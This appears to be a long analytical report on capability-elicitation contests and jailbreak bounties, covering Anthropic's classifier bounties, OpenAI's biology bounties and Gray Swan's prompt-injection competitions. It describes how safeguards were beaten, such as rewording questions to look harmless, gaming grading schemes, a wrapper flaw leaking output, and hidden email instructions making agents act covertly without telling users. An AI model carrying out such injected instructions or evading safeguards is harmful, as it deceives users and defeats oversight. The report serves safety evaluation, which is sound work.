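A contest in linguistics came much closer to holding the model fixed. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues) describes how 46 teams submitted 731 entries to solve problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which no one outside the olympiad had yet seen. Each entry had 30 minutes on one modest graphics chip with no internet access. The winner scored 19.8, while the organisers' best baseline scored 9.4 with the same model. Nine of the top ten teams used that model, so most of the difference came from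 how they ran it.

Some of the gains came from routine work, such as extracting a clean answer from the model's output. Thirty-three teams used a standard technique, having the model reason step by step, but it lowered scores by 1.6 points on average because the reasoning used up the time and made the answer hard to find. An evaluator who added only step-by-step reasoning, because it usually helps, would have gotten a lower score than by changing nothing.

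Entrants could also read one another's code, so good ideas spread quickly and the top entries ended up much alike. This probably raised the best score, but the 731 entries amounted to far fewer than 731 independent searches. Although the winner doubled the baseline, the two contest entries that the olympiad's jury marked would have ranked in the bottom 5% of human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8, running without the contest's limits, would have placed fourth out of 255. Good elicitation did not close that gap, but the contest gives little evidence of what the smaller model could do with more than half an hour.

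### Three public tests of a "cannot" claim

People outside the AI companies have also tested specific claims about what language models cannot do, sometimes for large prizes and sometimes for nothing.

Nobody offered a reward for getting a model to play chess. The programmer Grant Slatton had tried long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and reported that it could not play the game. On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) wrote that another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. OpenAI had released the model that day, according to *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023).

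Slatton's new prompt was much simpler than the old ones. It looked like the written record of a game between grandmasters, and the model continued it one move at a time. The earlier prompts had been designed to make the task clearer to a person, which made them less like the records the model had learned from. Carlini found that even the new model did only half as well on chess puzzles when the same position was reached through an implausible series of moves.

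The discovery does not quite refute the original claim, because both the model and the prompt had changed. Slatton blamed the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Willison (2024) describes later experiments in which adding three examples to the prompt gave a large boost. Willison also quotes an OpenAI paper that says the chess games in GPT-4's training data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI's staff could therefore have known where to look, while the public had to find the right prompt without that information.

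In April 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin offered $10,000 to anyone who could refute a claim about GPTs, the type of model behind ChatGPT. *GPTs dumb* describes the puzzle, which starts with a row of tokens of four kinds: A#, #A, B# and #B. When the # signs of two neighbours face each other, the solver deletes the pair if the letters match and swaps the two tokens if they don't. The solver repeats this until no such pairs remain. For example, B# A# #B #A B# reduces to B#.

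Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* required a winning prompt to solve at least 45 of 50 random 12-token puzzles. Entrants could use any public GPT model but could not train it further or let it run code. The AI newsletter *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge* reports that success rates rose from about 10% to more than 90% within 48 hours.

A 10% success rate is not strong evidence of ability here, because some random puzzles need no changes and a model can solve them by copying the question. Copying can't easily explain a 90% success rate. But Taelin's broader claim was that no GPT would ever solve 20-token puzzles without running code, and he had set the prize puzzles at 12 tokens to give entrants a fair chance. The winning prompt refuted the weaker claim about 12-token puzzles and left the broader one open, although it should have made anyone much less confident in it.

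The result also depended on the model. A second prize, of $2,500, rewarded the cheapest method. Its winner solved the 12 test puzzles for $2.76 with a large Claude 3 model, using a prompt written mostly by another entrant. The same person had earlier failed to reach the required success rate with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet. The smaller model may have been unable to reach it, but one person's attempts over a few days could not establish that.

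ARC Prize took much longer. It uses François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, in which a solver works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the low scores of leading AI systems in early 2024 as "clear evidence of the conceptual limitations" that were holding back general AI. The organisers offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on a hidden set of puzzles, but nobody had claimed the prize when the contest closed in November 2024.

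But the contest did not test the leading systems. Entries had to run on a single graphics chip without internet access, which ruled out models available only online. Six days after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, who also led the study of password-locked models, published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. His method had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. It scored 50% on the public puzzles, and ARC Prize reports that it scored 43% with about 2,000 programs per puzzle.

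This shows that GPT-4o could do far more than a single attempt would suggest, but not that the claim about conceptual limitations was wrong. A person doesn't need thousands of guesses to solve one of these puzzles, so someone who cares about efficient reasoning can reasonably see the 8,000 programs as confirming the limitation. Someone worried about misuse should still count the ability as present, because an attacker can make many attempts.

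In 2025, the organisers moved to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and raised the prize for scoring 85% to $700,000. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and that the best scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% thirteen months after that contest closed, and that the best reached 91.25%.

Better hardware doesn't seem to explain the jump. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says that entries in 2025 ran on four Nvidia L4 chips, and Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a 2026 entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard on the same hardware. Frieder used the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one. The 15,154 entries were therefore fairly good evidence of what people could do on that hardware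 with the open models and methods of 2025, but poor evidence of what they could do the following year. Frieder's account is also a warning to evaluators who try one improvement at a time and stop when each adds only a little.

### Paying outsiders for elicitation

Petrov and Volkov propose using elicitation bounties to regularly track what AI can do. Organisers already hold hundreds of hacking contests a year, so funders could add AI tracks for little money, and AI developers could use the results to check their own evaluations. Human teams working on the same challenges also give policymakers a comparison they can understand.

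The proposal is persuasive as a way to find abilities that internal teams have overlooked. If an outsider succeeds, it hardly matters how few people entered or why. Contests are much less useful for showing that a model lacks an ability, at least as Palisade ran them. For that, organisers would need to keep the model the same throughout, prevent it from refusing tasks, include tasks hard enough to separate the best entrants, and record how long each entrant worked on each task.

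It would also cost more than $7,500. In late 2024 AISI ran a bounty inviting outsiders to build tests of whether AI systems can act dangerously on their own, and harnesses to improve performance on planning, execution and coding tasks. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total, and gave £2,000 for computing costs to applicants who reached the building stage for a test. At those hourly rates, the 500 hours behind CAI would have cost £50,000 to £100,000. Palisade got them almost free because the company was building the tool anyway, but an organiser interested in an obscure biological task could not count on that.

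AISI's programme also avoids the problem of access. It offered to buy or license harnesses for its own staff to use in later tests, instead of rewarding the highest score in a public contest. Outsiders could contribute ideas without handling an unprotected model, and AISI could run the harnesses on models that the public cannot use. AISI could also keep the best harnesses private, whereas ARC Prize requires its winners to publish theirs. This matters when a harness that is good for testing an attack is also good for carrying one out. However, outsiders cannot adjust a harness to a model they have no access to, so AISI staff still have to do that before a failure is much evidence that the model cannot do the task.

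## Jailbreak bounties and prompt competitions

A capability contest is meant to find out what a model can do. In a jailbreak bounty, the developer usually knows already that the model can answer the forbidden questions, and pays outsiders to get those answers while the safeguards are on. Prompt competitions also test safeguards, but they reward many small successes, so they produce a success rate as well as winners.

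### From application to payout

Most bounties on weapons topics begin with an application. The developer looks for people with the skill and time to search properly, and for some sign that they won't misuse what they find.

It then sets a fixed list of questions that the system should refuse. A participant who got answers to real weapons questions would have dangerous instructions, so organisers use stand-in questions, which cover the forbidden subject but have answers that would do little harm.

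The organisers also have to decide how much detail counts as an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for its first such bounty. Staff put each question to a helpful-only model and built a marking scheme from the facts that commonly appeared in its answers. Another model marked each participant's output against the scheme. An output counted as jailbroken if it scored at least half of the helpful-only model's average.

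This method measures how much of the model's information gets past the safeguards, but not whether that information is correct. If the helpful-only model gets a procedure wrong, a participant who extracts the same mistakes can still win.

Participants also need feedback, because most of them can't judge an answer about a subject like toxicology. Anthropic told them which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme allowed one retry. A real attacker would not get this help. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak had answered.

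If nobody wins a jailbreak bounty, that supports only the claim that the safeguards work. The organisers needed a helpful-only model's answers to write the marking scheme, so they had seen what the model could produce before anyone started looking for a jailbreak.

A model can be capable of much more than users can get from it when its safeguards are on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model, with and without safeguards, all built on the same checkpoint. The model was highly capable on biology benchmarks, but every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of SecureBio's requests for help with evading screening.

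SecureBio also found a weakness that bounty participants could not have seen. OpenAI relies on both the model's own refusals and separate classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful content. With the classifiers off, an early variant of the model rarely refused the screening requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Someone testing only the production system would have seen every request refused and could not have known that the model itself rarely refused them.

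### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's bounty tested classifiers that checked both users' prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. The company had trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It ran the programme for two months with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties.

Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, choosing them for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. They included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic described the system's design to participants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

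Participants submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the helpful-only model gave. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report had more than five answers, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 to people who filled in surveys about their hours. Most of the rest must have been for partial successes.

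The most important qualification is that the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A system that refused everything would survive any bounty, so the absence of a universal jailbreak means little unless the refusal rate is also known. Anthropic had chosen to make this prototype as robust as possible, and the paper openly reports the high refusal rate. But nobody could sell a product that refused nearly half of its users' requests, so the bounty supports a safeguard claim only about a system that Anthropic could not have deployed.

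One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the software around the classifiers, which let through up to 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph) after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. They did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the classifiers' design, but the safeguard claim is about whether users can get the answers, and this user apparently could.

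The standard for success also assumed that each attacker works alone. At least four reports answered each of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, and more than 30 answered the easiest. A group that pooled its methods could therefore have got some kind of answer to every question without a universal jailbreak. It is less clear how useful those answers were. Many of the best reports had exploited the marking scheme, either by rewording a question until it seemed harmless or by getting the model to write so much that it mentioned enough of the expected facts. Sharma and colleagues think many of these outputs were much less helpful than their scores suggest.

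Sharma and colleagues also estimate how likely an attacker would be to get help with every step of a long scientific process. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, because the best participant got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps would be 0.6%. But some questions were consistently harder than others, and an attacker who fails at one step can try again or borrow someone else's method. They call the estimate illustrative, and it probably overstates how well the safeguards worked.

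Failed attempts are hard to interpret too. Anthropic took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and ran them on several versions of the system:

| Version | Share of prompts that got at least half the detail |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

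About 84% of the prompts failed even on a model that had no training to refuse. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that they were no longer asking for the same thing. Applying the rule of three to all the failed prompts would therefore credit the safeguards with stopping many attempts that would have failed anyway. The fall from 14% to 0.5% is better evidence, and suggests that the classifiers stopped about 96% of the prompts that would have succeeded without them.

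### A week open to the public

By early 2025, Anthropic had reduced the unnecessary refusals. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated system refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than Claude without classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The updated system also cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues had also found that no single technique in their automated tests answered all ten test questions, which they took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks.

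On 3 February, Anthropic invited the public to try. The demonstration used a different version of the system from the first bounty's and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, which participants had to pass in order. Anthropic did not give this version's refusal rate in its announcement. Two days later, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

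Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the teams used several separate jailbreaks and one used a universal jailbreak. The fourth used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and change the prompt substantially for some other questions. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two that had not won the advertised ones.

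The two programmes compare as follows:

| | First bounty | Public demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Entry | By application | Open to anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one level |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry | An automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
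| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | No figure in the announcement |
| Universal jailbreaks | None, leaving out the software fault | One, and one borderline |
| Paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Of the 13,960 people who took part, Anthropic counted only 339 as participants, leaving out anyone who had not passed at least one level. Those 339 had more than 300,000 chats with the system.

### Why one search failed and the other succeeded

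The different outcomes could quite easily be luck, and one universal jailbreak is too little data to conclude that the prototype was secure and its successor was not. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break, and each participant had the demonstration's success rate of 1 in 339. A group of 183 would then find no universal jailbreak 58% of the time. The figure is 28% if calculated from working time, which Anthropic roughly estimates at 4,720 hours for the bounty and 3,700 for the demonstration's 339 participants.

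Two other differences are better evidence that the prototype was harder to break. Its classifiers blocked so much that participants had less room to disguise a question as something harmless. The demonstration also had only eight questions, while the prototype had ten. A jailbreak with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all eight 17% of the time and on all ten 11% of the time.

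Feedback may have mattered more than either. In the demonstration, participants could submit an answer to the grader, change the prompt and try again. Participants in the bounty usually had one chance to revise a report. Repeated grading lets someone improve a jailbreak step by step without understanding the chemistry. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following the instructions, which is much slower.

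The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants faced a fixed target. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed weaknesses as people found them. Without these defenses, the demonstration was easier to beat than a real deployment, so the four successes overstate what an attacker could have done unnoticed. A null result here would have been stronger evidence than one from a live service.

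Open entry may also have let in people that a selection committee would have missed. But the first bounty accepted about half of its applicants, including newcomers, and there is no record of whether the four winning teams had applied to that one. The evidence can't separate the effect of wider entry from the effects of a weaker system and more feedback.

The demonstration does show that Anthropic's automated tests had been too reassuring. The 10,000 prompts included attacks meant to get around classifiers, but none of them came from a person who had spent days learning how this particular system reacted. (Anthropic has since built newer classifiers and put them through further tests.)

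### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced four rounds of a similar bounty, each for specified products:

| Announced | Product | Questions | Top prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex Desktop app | Five, on biology | $25,000 |
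| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 until 27 July, and GPT-5.6 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) describes the first round, which offered the main prize for a single prompt that would get all ten answers from a clean chat. A separate $10,000 prize would go to the first team to get all ten with several prompts. OpenAI invited trusted biology red-teamers and considered applications from others, who had to provide their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. All participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies, their findings and all communications.

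OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes and the secrecy but added a rule that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. The rule makes sense if flagged accounts lose access quickly, but an attacker who gets all ten answers before losing access still has them. If nobody won under this rule, it would show only that no participant had got all ten answers with one prompt and without triggering moderation.

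OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions, which should make a universal jailbreak easier to find if the questions are similarly difficult. It also stopped advertising a prize for using several prompts, although OpenAI could still reward partial wins. Anthropic had defined a universal jailbreak as a strategy that a participant could adapt to each question, but OpenAI asked for a single prompt. An unclaimed prize would therefore not show whether a patient attacker could get the same answers with five different prompts.

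The round covered only Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, which narrows the claim further. If the app's safeguards differ from ChatGPT's, failure to break them is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, with rolling applications, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). That is less than a third of the $172,000 that its ordinary security programme offers for the most serious flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

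OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any of these rounds. Its announcements omit the number of participants, the hours they spent and whether anyone has won. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone succeeded, because OpenAI might have raised it either because nobody had and it wanted more effort, or because people had and it valued what they found.

The lack of a public winner should hardly change anyone's estimate either, because it is about equally likely whether or not someone has won. A winner who had signed the agreement would stay silent, and so would everyone who had failed.

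Even an announced null result might not much change the estimated probability that a jailbreak exists. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter reviewing AI releases, notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI reported finding and fixing biology jailbreaks in that model, and he presumes that plenty more remain. That is a guess, but a sensible starting point because people have broken so many earlier systems. If someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and the bounty had a 60% chance of finding one if it did, an unclaimed prize lowers the probability only to 78%.

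The result would also soon be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI noticed these two models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones and adjusted what they refuse. A clean result for GPT-5.6 would not have revealed that weakness. An ongoing programme can move on to each new model, but outsiders would benefit only if OpenAI reported results for each one separately.

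### Competitions that count successes

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs prompt competitions on a public platform called the Arena. The competitions mostly test agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act for a user. In a typical scenario, a participant tries to make an agent break its operator's rules, either by talking to it directly or by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email. The second method is called indirect prompt injection.

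*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition that began on 8 March 2025, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers released new scenarios in weekly waves and hid the models' names. Automated judges made the first decisions, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded total successes, speed and being first to break a model.

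A later competition covered only indirect injections. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final message to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competing for a share of $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

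All 13 models failed at least some of the time, so the competition gave no null result for any model as a whole. It did show that a short search can be misleading. At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester making independent attempts would need about 140 for an even chance of at least one success, and a tester who stopped after 50 would find nothing 78% of the time. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

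The percentages apply to this crowd under these rules, and an ordinary user's risk could be quite different. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often wouldn't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. But participants were free to choose their targets, and a few skilled people contributed far more than the rest, so a low rate in a scenario that the best attackers ignored would be weak evidence of safety.

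These competitions have even less bearing than the biology bounties on claims that a model cannot do something. One scenario involved making an agent mark an important email as read, and nobody doubts that it can.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the competition offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to add new scenarios each week until 2 November.

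The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the Arena opened in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. If people like that drop out, success rates could fall even if the models are no more secure. To compare one year with the next, organisers would need to bring back some of the same people or include an old model as a reference.

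### Why biology programmes are rarely open to all

A hidden instruction that makes a simulated agent mishandle an email does no damage outside the Arena. But a universal jailbreak for biology might work on a live product with many millions of users, and its finder could use it, sell it or post it online before the developer fixed it. Using harmless stand-in questions doesn't remove this risk, because a jailbreak that works on them may also work on harmful ones. This is the best reason for vetting participants and making them sign confidentiality agreements.

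An open contest would also make real attackers harder to spot. Developers normally watch for accounts that keep asking about weapons. If OpenAI invited everyone to attack ChatGPT's biology safeguards, someone with bad intentions could pass as one of thousands of contestants. OpenAI avoids this by moving accepted applicants to a separate bounty platform.

The questions and marking schemes are also sensitive. A detailed marking scheme reveals which facts the developer thinks a weapon-maker needs, and unlimited public access to the grader would help weapon-makers check their progress.

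Anthropic's demonstration is a counterexample, since anyone could attack it for a week and the company named the winners afterwards. But it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic was developing the classifiers mainly for more capable future models. This suggests that developers can most safely open a test to everyone when the model isn't very dangerous, and that they have good reason to restrict entry once it is dangerous enough for the result to matter.

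Vetting can also make a search stronger if the developer gives the people it vets more access. OpenAI's bounties have mostly not done this. The 2025 rounds and the July 2026 programme required participants to already have ChatGPT accounts, and none of the four announcements offered a model without safeguards. By contrast, when AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could attack the others one at a time.

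Kahn reports that Gray Swan's public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes test models without safeguards. A null result from one of these private contests could be evidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task, if the participants were trying to get its best performance on that task.

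Developers can publish the results of a bounty without publishing the jailbreaks. Anthropic's account of its first bounty gave the number of applicants and active participants, the reports, the payments, the best partial result and the refusal rate, but withheld some details of the system for security. OpenAI could publish the same information for each round of its biology bounty, and say whether anyone won and, if so, whether it has since fixed the flaw.

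## What the rewards lead people to search for

OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. Someone who thinks 25 hours of work would give them a 5% chance of winning can expect to earn $2,500 on average, or $100 an hour. They should start if they value their time at less than that, and stop once another hour would add too little to their chances, which for someone who values their time at $100 an hour means less than 0.2 percentage points.

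### How much searching a prize pays for

A prize has to be very large to make it worth searching for an ability that is hard to find and may not exist. Suppose an ability takes 2,000 hours to find on average if a model has it. Searchers who are sure it exists then need a prize of $200,000 to earn an average of $100 an hour. If they think there is only a 30% chance that it exists, they need about $670,000.

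The prize needed to keep people searching grows as the search goes on. Under the wide spread of beliefs used earlier, 3,000 hours without a find lower the probability that the ability exists to 18%, and the expected rate if it does exist to one find per 8,000 hours. The prize would then have to be about $4.5 million for the next hour to be worth $100. People working for a fixed prize will therefore give up on an unlikely ability long before they have ruled it out. A salaried tester costs the same for the 3,001st hour as for the first.

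If only the first finder gets paid, each person also has less reason to work as more people enter. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, modelled contests in which entrants try many solutions without knowing which will work. With equally able entrants, each one's chance of winning is their share of all the trials. They add trials until the last one costs as much as the extra chance is worth, so if n people compete for a prize R and each trial costs c, each person makes R(n − 1)/(n²c) trials. For a $50,000 prize and trials that each take an hour and cost $100, the formula gives:

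| Entrants | Each one's chance of winning | Hours each | Hours in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 125 | 250 |
| 10 | 10% | 45 | 450 |
| 20 | 5% | 24 | 475 |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 495 |

Increasing the number of entrants from 10 to 100 raises the total hours by just 10%. The total cannot exceed 500 hours, which is the prize divided by the cost of an hour.

These figures assume that someone always wins, but a bounty may go unclaimed. Entrants who care only about money and judge their chances correctly will together spend no more than the prize times the chance that anyone wins it. If there is a 10% chance that someone will claim the $50,000, the prize justifies at most 50 hours of searching. A company that offers $1 million for something everyone considers impossible could therefore get almost no searching and pay nothing.

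Many people take part for reasons other than money. Anthropic paid about $20 per hour of participants' time in its first jailbreak bounty and about $15 per hour in its public demonstration. The makers of CAI earned $1.50 an hour in Palisade's contest. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that executives at TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, said cash prizes made little difference to performance. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests offered cash prizes. Competitors also wanted a high public rating, which some employers looked at when hiring.

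A bounty with a strict confidentiality agreement loses much of this free effort, because winners can't show anyone what they did. The calculation based on money alone is therefore probably more accurate for OpenAI's biology bounties than for an open contest with a leaderboard.

Small prizes can attract many people who do little searching. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) describes a contest in which OpenAI asked for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic outputs. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 in credits. That averages less than $7 per entry, or four minutes' pay at $100 an hour. One researcher felt that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, but mainly blamed the way the contest was set up.

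### When more entrants help

If extra entrants barely add to the total hours, the reason to invite them must be what they do differently. Earlier economists often advised organisers to limit entry, in some models to just two contestants, so that each had a reason to work hard. Terwiesch and Xu found that this advice can be wrong when the organiser cares only about the best result. For trial-and-error problems, free entry is then always best, because the total number of trials keeps rising with more entrants, even if slowly. Free entry is not best when the organiser cares about the average result.

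Someone testing an inability claim cares about the best result, since one success refutes the claim. But in the contest model, if taking part has a fixed cost f, a prize of R attracts at most √(R/f) entrants. An application, a confidentiality agreement and a few hours of learning the rules could easily take $500 worth of someone's time. At that cost, a $50,000 prize would attract at most ten people motivated by the money. Terwiesch and Xu suggest that organisers may gain by paying part of this cost.

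Boudreau and colleagues tested the theory using TopCoder's records. The company split competitors into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gave them 75 minutes to solve three problems. Room sizes varied for reasons such as people not turning up, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem. They had 9,661 observations on 645 problems. They also separated problems that drew on one area of knowledge, which usually had a standard solution method, from problems that combined several.

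| Effect of one more competitor | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All problems | −4.6 points | −0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| One area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Relative to the typical best score of 314, going from 15 to 20 competitors raised the best score by about 3.5% on problems that combined several areas and lowered it by about 9% on the others. These effects are modest, and nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results don't show what happens when a contest grows from 20 people to 2,000. Competitors also had a fixed 75 minutes, so they could vary only how hard they concentrated, whereas bounty hunters can also quit.

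Still, the pattern is useful. Jailbreaking a new system is more like the problems that combined several areas, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Fine-tuning a model on a known kind of task has a fairly standard method, so a few well-paid experts would probably do it better than a crowd.

### An unclaimed prize as a price

An unclaimed prize might still provide a way to measure security in dollars. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. If a company buys a flaw for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the flaw for the same price. To establish a minimum, the company offers a reward for every distinct flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. The cost to break is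 then at least the reward, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have collected the money.

Schechter also suggested raising the reward over time. A searcher with a cheap method who waits for a higher reward risks someone else reporting the flaw first. The company therefore avoids overpaying for easy finds, and the latest reward it had to pay is an estimate of the cost to break.

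An unclaimed $50,000 bounty suggests that a universal jailbreak costs at least $50,000 to find, but only if the people who could find one know about the prize, may enter, trust the company to judge fairly, and have no better offer from another buyer. They must also expect to be paid for what they find. Suppose four equally good searchers could each find a jailbreak for $20,000, but only the first will get the $50,000. If all four compete, each can expect $12,500 on average, which is less than the search would cost. They may therefore all stay away, leaving the prize unclaimed even though a jailbreak costs only $20,000 to find.

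OpenAI's biology bounty only partly meets these conditions. It is open only to applicants OpenAI accepts, and the company publishes no record of past awards that would let them judge whether it pays fairly. Outsiders also can't tell whether reports have stopped. In Gray Swan's prompt competitions, participants kept succeeding at a steady rate, so for ordinary misbehaviour by agents, developers are far from the point where Schechter's minimum applies.

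Even if we knew that breaking a model cost at least $50,000, we would know little about whether richer attackers could do it. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined an attacker with a computing budget in the millions. Jailbreaks are also easy to copy, so once someone shares one, the next user pays almost nothing. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) treats the $4,000 that Russian hackers charged for a Windows exploit as a measure of Windows' security. But the hackers sold the exploit to anyone who had the cash, so the price for each buyer could have been much lower than the cost of finding the flaw.

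The size of a bounty is more informative when someone wins it than when no one does. Someone won Taelin's $10,000 within 48 hours, which showed that this amount was enough to bring out an ability Taelin had thought GPT models lacked. ARC Prize's unclaimed $700,000 showed less, since in a contest the following year four teams passed the score that had been required to win it.

### Schneier's objection

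The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) that an unclaimed prize is not evidence of security. He objected that such contests usually have arbitrary rules, that nobody controls or measures the analysis, and that the prizes are too small. One of his examples was FEAL, an encryption method whose designers offered a prize for decoding a file. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other means.

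Schneier's complaint about contest rules applies only partly to AI. His main concern was that organisers often kept the algorithm secret, while cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything except the key. Most people who attack ChatGPT can't see inside it either, so a contest with ordinary access imitates their attacks reasonably well, though not those of someone who has stolen the weights. Some bounty rules are also arbitrary in Schneier's sense, such as those that depend on whether a jailbreak takes one prompt or five, which doesn't matter to an attacker.

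Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours provide 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all try the same things. AI developers can answer this better than contest organisers could in 1998, because contestants' attempts pass through the developers' servers. But if a developer announces only that nobody won, without describing what people tried, readers still can't tell how much the attempts overlapped.

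Whether a prize is too small, as Schneier argued, depends on the task. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks of a cryptographer's time, which Schneier thought too little even to start on the code. But people can try to jailbreak a chatbot in a few minutes out of curiosity, and nearly 14,000 people tried Anthropic's demonstration. Getting a model to perform its best on an obscure laboratory problem is more like the slow work Schneier had in mind, and a small prize is unlikely to pay for it.

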